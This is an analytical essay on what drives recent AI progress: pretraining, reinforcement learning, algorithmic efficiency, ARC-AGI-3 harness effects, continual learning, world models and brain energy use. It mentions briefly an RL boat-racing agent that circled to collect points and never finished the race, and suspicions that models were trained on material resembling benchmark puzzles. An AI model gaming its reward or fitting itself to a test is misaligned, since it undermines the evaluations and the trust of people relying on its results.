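The flat stretch in OpenAI's series coincides with some of the fastest progress on other measures. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 155, and the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Unless the tokenizer change hides a large drop in pretraining loss, most of that improvement must have come from something else.

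Kaplan made the point by comparing loss with Anthropic's internal version of the index. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points apart, yet their losses differ by only 0.002. Most of the difference in scores comes from the RL that OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

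Of the models in the table, GPT-4.5 comes closest to testing the effect of scaling up pretraining alone, because OpenAI made it larger than its predecessors and did not train it as a reasoning model. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining compute did help. But o1's gain over GPT-4o was one and a half times as large, with no reduction in loss. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as one would expect from its lower loss, so reports that it showed the end of scaling were overstated. It disappointed people mainly because a cheaper way to improve models had just become available.

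GPT-5 is further evidence against explaining recent progress by hardware alone. Epoch AI estimated that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was clearly more capable. According to IT之家, Kaplan has also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is about five times that figure. A company can evidently build a better model with less training compute than a competitor used a year earlier.

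In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the jump in ability with Claude Mythos may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. A smaller model can also benefit from compute that isn't counted in its own total, for instance when developers train it on a larger model's answers.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

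Progress that didn't come from pretraining may still have come from compute, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of it. For 2023 to 2025, skeptics who say pretraining stalled and companies that say compute kept producing gains may both be right.

Epoch AI's index began rising faster at roughly the same time as reasoning models arrived and companies focused more on RL, which supports a large role for RL and reasoning. In a separate analysis of four measures of ability, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. It warns against crediting any one cause, because within the same few months companies increased inference, used more RL and had models write out their reasoning.

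One of the four measures, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests reinforcement learning has not focused on. If that is why, part of the improvement since 2024 is specific to the kinds of work that companies trained for, and the faster trend on other tests overstates models' general improvement.

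The early gains from RL added little to training compute but made models more expensive to run, because each answer needed many more tokens. Longer time horizons might therefore reflect only higher spending on each task. Redwood Research tested this with METR's data by dividing the cost of a model's successful attempts by the cost of hiring a person for the same task. If an engineer would charge $1,000 for a day's work and the model uses $50 of inference, the ratio is 0.05. The ratio at each model's 50% horizon had not increased across successive frontier models. When the analysis capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, about $31 in this example, horizons still doubled roughly every three months.

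So companies did not get longer horizons by spending ever more on models relative to the cost of the people they might replace. They may still have used more computation, since a day's work takes far more tokens than a minute's. Cheaper tokens offset the extra use, and they come partly from faster chips and partly from models that need less calculation.

Marcus credits many of the recent gains to tools such as code interpreters, programs that verify answers, and "harnesses", the software that manages a model's work, rather than to bigger models or RL. These additions can have a large effect, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows. But OpenAI's loss series covers base models with no tools or harness, so they cannot explain why the loss fell in 2026. Marcus was responding to METR's Mythos result, several months before OpenAI published the series.

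### How fast methods have improved

Researchers often measure improvements in methods by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, which agree surprisingly well. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025. *Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated about threefold a year, using open models to remove the effects of competition on prices and adjusting for the falling price of hardware.

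These figures allow a rough division of the credit. Suppose that efficiency improves threefold a year, while total compute grows about 3.75-fold, as Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to compare them is by their logarithms:

share due to compute = ln(3.75)/[ln(3.75) + ln(3)] ≈ 55%

With Amodei's figure the share is 49%. On this accounting, compute is responsible for about half of recent progress.

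The calculation is useful mainly as evidence against two extreme claims, that hardware did nearly everything and that it hardly mattered. But it applies industry-wide averages to all progress and assumes that a threefold saving in compute contributes as much as a threefold increase. It also handles RL poorly, because the efficiency estimates mostly describe how much compute models need to reach an existing level of performance, whereas o1 did things that no earlier model had done with any amount of compute.

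"Better methods" can also mean better data, which is a different kind of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two by experiment. They took a publicly available training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the last was that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest text collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to select text that improves models.

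Patel and Han then trained models on many combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare losses fairly because the models had trained on different text, so they compared average scores on ten relatively easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new.

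If the gains from data and recipes multiply, together they had the same effect over six years as a 44-fold increase in compute, or about 1.9-fold a year. A threefold gain every year would have equaled a more than 700-fold increase over the same period. Part of the gap may come from using only public methods, and part from the choice of tests. The models were also tiny. Training Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute as training the largest of them.

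Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose text carefully, while a large one can benefit from plenty of mediocre text. They also think that much research on models was never mainly about efficiency. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many of the most important changes since 2019 prevented these failures. Such changes show little benefit in an experiment at 10^19 FLOP because small models don't run into these problems.

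A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how much faster training can get without more hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on standardized chips. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they made 82 improvements that together cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. However, the contest also rewards changes that make the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, and techniques that work on a small model may not work on a large one.

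### Methods that work better at larger scale

The rough division into halves assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size, but with many methods the proportion varies. A mixture of experts, for example, divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The model can store more without doing more calculation, but this may help little when the network is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect of scale with invented numbers. If the method saves a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in one of 10^25, researchers who adopt it and then enlarge their models will measure a fourfold gain in efficiency, even though most of that gain appeared only because they had more compute.

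Another of his invented examples can show how this affects the division of credit between compute and new methods. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the total improvement is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

One calculation starts with compute: the company used three times as much, which leaves a factor of 3.3 for the new methods. Another starts with the new methods, applied at the 2025 scale. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting smaller model, the new methods contributed a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 4 for compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 48% of the gain in the first calculation and 60% in the second. Both are correct. The 12-point difference came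 from using the new methods and the larger scale together, so no further measurement can assign it to one of them.

Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months. If so, he expects the discrepancy to be small, because compute doesn't grow much in that time. Recent efficiency gains are the relevant evidence for his question, which is whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed stock of chips. Over a longer period the discrepancy can be much bigger. A method that is nearly useless in an experiment at 10^19 FLOP could be indispensable in a frontier training run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

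### Compute used for research

Companies also need computing power to find better methods. Researchers usually can't tell without testing whether a change to a network will help, so they train models with and without it. METR interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors and found that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. For this reason, METR's measure of the cost of progress includes compute for experiments as well as people's time. At a frontier company, the experiments are much bigger. If researchers test 200 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of a full training run, the tests use twice as much compute as the run.

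Some methods work better at larger scale, which makes it harder to separate the contribution of hardware from that of algorithms. In Davidson's example, a team limited to 10^20 FLOP per experiment sees a 10% gain from a method and may well dismiss it as noise, while a team that can test at 10^25 FLOP finds that the same method gives a gain of a factor of 4. More hardware can therefore speed up algorithmic progress without appearing in the compute total of any released model.

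AI systems now do some of this research, which is another use for compute. METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's work. The models' abilities had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) and stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. If so, without that help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

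The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the speedup at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might limit further progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't good enough at the time.

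METR's judgment deserves more weight because METR had access to confidential research and unreleased models, while nostalgebraist had only sparse public scores. But outsiders can't check the redacted parts. The two explanations also lead to different expectations. A late switch to RL would give Anthropic a gain that OpenAI has already had, while AI assistance could keep increasing as the assistants improve.

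Hardware matters under either explanation. AI assistants and the experiments they propose run on chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would still find better methods, but every large experiment would take capacity away from training or from paying customers. Researchers could also no longer learn how a method behaves at a scale nobody has tried.

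## Abilities that more scale may not supply

More computing power explains much of AI's recent progress, but it may still leave out something that general intelligence needs. Most critics who accept the record of scaling make some version of the same argument:

1. AGI requires a certain ability.
2. Present systems lack it.
3. Scaling will not supply it.
4. No modest addition to present methods will supply it either.

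The critics' conclusion depends on the last of these claims, but they usually say the least about it. Companies keep changing their methods as they scale, and have already trained models to reason at length. If one more change of that size would supply the missing ability, the lack of that ability would only delay AGI.

Some critics of relying on scaling helped to make it work. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and thinks the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Yann LeCun said while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Both object to scaling alone, but neither wants to give up large computers.

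### Learning from few examples

Current AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. A teenager in Florida can get a driver's license after 50 hours of supervised practice, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, according to Transformer, plus billions in simulation. Its road mileage is over 130,000 times the teenager's, but its cars still sometimes drive in circles. Language models also train on far more words than a person encounters. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day would meet about 200 million by the age of 18, while a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains more than 10 trillion words.

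Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models generalize much worse than people. In a 2025 interview, he compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a student who practices for 100 hours and does well. He wants researchers to look for better ways of learning and test them with plenty of compute.

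The driving comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because the teenager has already spent 16 years watching things move and has a brain that evolution prepared for the job. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organization Convergent Research, suggests that people may be better only at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world", rather than at learning in general.

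A trained language model can also learn quickly in one sense. If a prompt contains a few sentences translated into an invented language, the model can often translate another without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Pretraining may play roughly the same role for a model as evolution and childhood do for a person. If so, it is fair to compare a trained model with an adult facing the same new task, rather than with someone who has yet to develop. Critics answer that in-context learning works only when the new task resembles something in the training data.

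### ARC-AGI and a predicted limit

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test, published in 2019, to be easy for people and hard for systems that rely on stored patterns. Each puzzle is different and shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "keep only the largest shape", and apply it to a new grid. In 2024, Chollet said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set back progress toward it by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

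For about five years, the scores supported his view. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the newest version of the test, reports that the best entry in a 2020 contest reached only about 20%, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next few years but still did badly. In 2024, a contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on each puzzle's own examples before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made large gains soon afterwards.

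The puzzles in version 2, from March 2025, require several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. That year's contest winner scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Chollet seems to have been right about pretraining. His foundation reports that the latest base models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026 when they didn't reason before answering. But training the same kind of network to reason was enough to do well on it, so he was wrong about language models as a whole, at least on this test.

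Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the developers tried not to make them resemble existing video games.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the developers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Each game can therefore be solved by at least some people, but an average person can't necessarily solve them all.

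The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success:

level score = (human actions/AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for that level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model solved 60% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games by this measure.

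The best scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models, rose very quickly in 2026:

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

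### Why one model has two scores

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, which determine how much of its own past the model can access. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record when it grows too long instead of discarding the oldest part.

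OpenAI had complained about the test's setup in July. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. Turning on the same two features raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

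Memory seems to have held Astra back as well, and it mattered more than how hard the model thought about its next move. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps more of the model's past than the Standard harness does, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than Astra scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

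The lower figure is the better one for comparing models, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with software its customers can also use. News reports that set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% exaggerated the progress by comparing results from different harnesses. Chollet thinks the higher figure is legitimate in principle. After OpenAI's complaint, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepted general settings open to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

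ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI. It believes an AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. The score also does not account for cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the human testers earned less than $18 for each game they completed.

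### When a predicted limit falls

The best score with the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. This makes the launch scores much weaker evidence that present systems lacked some essential ability and would continue to lack it. How much weaker depends on what the companies changed, which they mostly do not disclose.

Companies may have trained their models on many similar puzzles. ARC Prize suspects this happened, intentionally or not, with versions 1 and 2 of its test. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's own code for colors, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the code wasn't in the prompt. A company can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that pass, until the training data covers nearly every kind of puzzle the test might contain.

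Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning.

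This evidence doesn't concern Astra, and ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. Even if Astra had practiced on thousands of similar games, it would still have had to discover the rules of each new one. But under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that practice would count as experience and make the result less impressive.

AI systems' success on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that some modest addition to scale can help. It is weaker evidence about whether scaling alone would have been enough, because training methods and harnesses changed along with the amount of compute. The test is also unrepresentative in that a program can score it, so companies can train on similar tasks with RL. We should therefore expect AI systems to succeed on the next test of this kind too, but that would be little evidence about abilities that nobody knows how to score automatically.

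The ARC-AGI-3 paper proposes such a limit. It argues that reasoning models can automate any field where the base model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. The contrast seems too strong, since people also reason badly about subjects they know nothing about. But the two conditions do describe the fields where progress has been fastest.

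### Learning after deployment

A new employee may be of little use in the first week and very good after six months. A language model doesn't improve this way by default, because its parameters don't change while it works and it starts each session without any memory of earlier ones. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this complaint in an October 2025 interview with Patel, saying that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. He thought AGI was about a decade away.

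The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the model's context, the text it can see while working. If the context held a million tokens, about 750,000 words, and a job involved 20,000 words a day of messages, documents and the model's own reasoning, the context would be full in less than eight weeks. After that, software has to summarize older material or store it in searchable files. The jump in Astra's scores shows that this can work well over the length of a game.

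Files store facts better than skills. A model can note that a client dislikes phone calls and follow the note months later. It is harder to write down what an experienced editor has learned about when to leave a sentence alone. Training the model further on its own work might capture such skills, but new training can damage old abilities, and a company would need a way to tell which experiences were worth learning from.

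On the ten-part psychometric test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 70% for reasoning, 40% for vision and 0% for storing long-term memories. GPT-4 had also scored 0% for memory storage, so the rise in the overall score from GPT-4's 27% to GPT-5's 57% came entirely from other abilities. At least between those two models, neither more compute nor better training improved memory storage.

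The overall score can hide such a gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets excellence in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5 would score zero if the overall score were instead the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent, and says many models use huge contexts or searchable files "to fake persistence".

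An employer may not care whether the persistence is fake if the work improves. Aguilera Briones questions whether items from human tests measure the same property in machines. Testing a model over several months of a real job would be more informative than either the psychometric score or a session of games. The GPT-5 scores are also from 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models' vision or reasoning.

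Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", and his former student David Silver propose a more radical change. They think intelligence comes from trial and error. Silver led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, including AlphaZero, until 2026. In April he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company where he hopes to build systems that learn everything from their own experience, without imitating human data. Companies now use reinforcement learning mostly to refine what a model has learned from text, but Silver wants it to produce the intelligence itself.

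In chess, AlphaZero had a clear goal and could play millions of quick games, but an AI learning to work in a hospital would have neither advantage. In an early OpenAI experiment, RL agents playing a boat-racing game scored by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. Pretraining on human writing at least gives a model some information about what people mean by a race. Ineffable has no product yet, so there are no results to compare with those of language models. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* classifies continual learning as an evolution of present methods. If that is right, companies could add it without starting over.

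### Understanding the physical world

LeCun's main complaint is that predicting words or pixels is a poor way to learn how the world works. A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move, which is nearly impossible and hardly ever matters. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), first turns its input into a compressed description and then predicts the description, which can leave out the leaves' movement but include the movement of a car.

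A world model would predict how a scene will develop and how an action would change it, so an agent could try out several actions in the model before choosing one. A robot using Meta's world model, V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects on command that it had not seen before. Yann LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. He also expects to need a second system that acts and learns from the consequences.

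Other companies' world models look impressive but are still limited. Google's Genie 3 makes realistic scenes from a written description, but an agent can explore them for only a few minutes and can do little besides walk and jump. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded, says such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, who runs the startup Odyssey, describes current world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

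Companies need vastly more data to improve world models, but people post far fewer first-person videos of household chores than they post text. Some startups therefore pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they do housework, according to Transformer. So LeCun and his rivals all expect to scale something, though they disagree about what. The large AI companies are also hedging. Google DeepMind and Meta both have world-model projects, and a language model might eventually use a world model much as it now uses a code interpreter.

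The evidence that language models lack a usable model of the world is mixed. The clearest failure is a model that gave good directions in New York but had an incoherent internal map of the city. But Astra recorded the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and planned with them, and when given a programming environment, it also wrote simulations of some of the games. Those worlds were flat and every action had a predictable effect, so a kitchen would be a much harder test.

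AGI may not require any of this. A system that could do all the cognitive work of an architect or a lawyer but couldn't load a dishwasher would satisfy a definition limited to cognitive work. It might not satisfy OpenAI's older definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", since much of that work is physical. LeCun would answer that people draw on the same understanding of cause and effect when they plan a product launch. If he is right, models that lack that understanding should also fail at planning that involves no physical objects.

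### Long, untidy work

Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable and that developers should combine them with symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and programs. He thinks the gains from code interpreters and harnesses vindicate him. These gains support his view that networks benefit from such tools, but they also weaken the case against present methods, because companies found the tools easy to add. He also points out that there are no time horizons for 95% or 99% success, the level many jobs need.

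OpenAI and Google have begun to publish success rates for real work inside the companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compared them with the time horizons that benchmarks suggest. At 80% success, he estimates a horizon of about nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear requests and faulty tools. Google's benchmark estimate was 41 times as long, and OpenAI's was 33 times as long.

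Part of the gap comes from how the companies and METR measure time. METR bases its horizons on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Applying the full factor of ten shrinks OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to about threefold, which is still large, and the true correction may be smaller.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports higher success rates on long tasks than a 16-minute horizon would suggest. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. If agents made errors at a constant rate and never recovered from them, an 80% success rate at 16 minutes would imply about 8% at three hours and less than 1% at six. The reported rates are much higher, so task length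 is evidently not the main reason that agents fail.

The kind of work matters more than the length of the task. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent that is dependable at monitoring may be poor at writing this code, even if the tasks are equally long, so an average across all the tasks describes neither ability very well.

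Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. But success on the longer tasks roughly doubled in seven months, so the trend depends on which part of the data one uses. Employees may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an agent, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped.

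METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bears on the same problem as Naam's essay, though it was not a reply to him. It was published on November 20, at about the same time as the essay. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The results were much worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

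This weakness in judgment fits the way companies train models, because RL needs a score and it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. Scaling up RL on tasks with clear answers might still improve judgment indirectly, as studying mathematics sometimes does for people, but so far judgment has lagged well behind coding.

### What researchers expect

The most often quoted survey on this question is part of the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

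The result shows that doubts about scaling were common among AI researchers, not just a few famous dissenters. But the survey predates nearly all the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and all of it on ARC-AGI-3. It also doesn't specify what counts as "current approaches", so in early 2025 one respondent might have counted large-scale RL for reasoning as current and another as new.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, as Transformer reports. The other possibility, in his view, is that existing techniques can scale up to AGI "with some innovation". Even this optimistic case requires more than scaling, so his estimate is compatible with the view of the 76%. Companies are also spending money in case something is missing. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the network design behind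 today's language models, to study new designs.

### Whether AI could find the missing methods

Scaling might lead to AGI even if it never directly supplies the missing abilities, because a large enough system might be a good enough researcher to invent them. Marblestone says nobody has to claim that scaling will solve continual learning automatically, since a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve" it. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks going outside the present paradigm will be too hard for language models. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

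*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives some early evidence from OpenAI's staff, who say that people were responsible for most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped to carry them out. Some pretraining researchers had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

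METR's finding that AI sped up progress at Anthropic is weaker evidence for this route than it may seem. Agents can speed up research considerably by running experiments and fixing code while people choose the direction, but inventing a different way to learn is harder than running the current experiments faster. Naam also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

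An AI system that lacks continual learning may never find a method for it if the search itself requires continual learning. A human researcher who spends two years on a problem changes along the way and learns from failed attempts what to try next. Written notes may be enough to replace this kind of learning, however, and thousands of agents can share what each has tried.

A system doesn't need excellent judgment if it can try enough ideas and recognize a good result. Researchers can score some new methods quickly, for example by checking whether a changed network reaches a lower loss, and AI agents could search among such changes much as they search for proofs. A method for learning on the job is much slower to check. Testing one that is meant to work over six months takes about six months of experience. Simulated jobs could shorten the test, but only if they resemble real jobs closely enough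 for the method to work outside the simulation.

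## Comparing the energy use of brains and data centers

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as an LED light bulb. The computing hardware at Amazon's New Carlisle site could draw as much power as 52 million brains. Because AI companies' methods use so much more energy than the brain, some people conclude that these methods can't lead to general intelligence.

The New Carlisle data center can train models and answer requests from many people at once, so a fair comparison with a brain has to specify what each is doing. One can compare the power they need for the same amount of computation, the energy they need to learn, or the energy they use to finish a task. Computers need at least tens of thousands of times as much energy as the brain to learn, but they may already use less energy on some tasks.

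### Power while working

Comparing the power use of brains and computers requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts it at an exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second. By that estimate, the brain is a million times more efficient than the Frontier supercomputer, which needs 20 megawatts to do the same amount of computation. When a reader asked how anyone had measured this, Advait Madhavan, who wrote the post, replied that researchers' estimates range from 10^15 to 10^18 and are "back of the envelope".

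The most thorough attempt at an estimate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- Estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.
- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
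- Use the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper bound.
- Use the amount of communication inside the brain as evidence of its capacity.

He gave most weight to the first method, which suggested between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. A simplified calculation shows why the range is so wide. If the brain has 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) and each carries one signal every ten seconds, a model that uses one operation per signal needs 10^13 FLOP/s. With 10^15 synapses, one signal per second and 100 operations per signal, the model needs 10^17 FLOP/s.

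Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10%. One H100 chip matches his central estimate and draws up to 700 watts, which would make the brain about 35 times more efficient. Other estimates give very different ratios:

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | H100 chips needed | Power of the chips | Multiple of the brain's 20 watts |
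|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 7 watts | 0.35 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts | 35 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 70 kilowatts | 3,500 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 35,000 |

Even if NIST is right that the brain performs the equivalent of an exaflop, AI chips would need 35,000 times the brain's power to match it, compared with a million times for the Frontier supercomputer. One reason for the difference is that Frontier's exaflop is measured in 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

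The table covers only a data center's chips. In an estimate for Grok 4's training, Epoch AI assumed that other computing hardware doubles the power draw, that cooling and power conversion add another 20%, and that average draw is three-quarters of the peak. Under these assumptions, an H100 accounts for about 1,280 watts, as much as 64 brains use.

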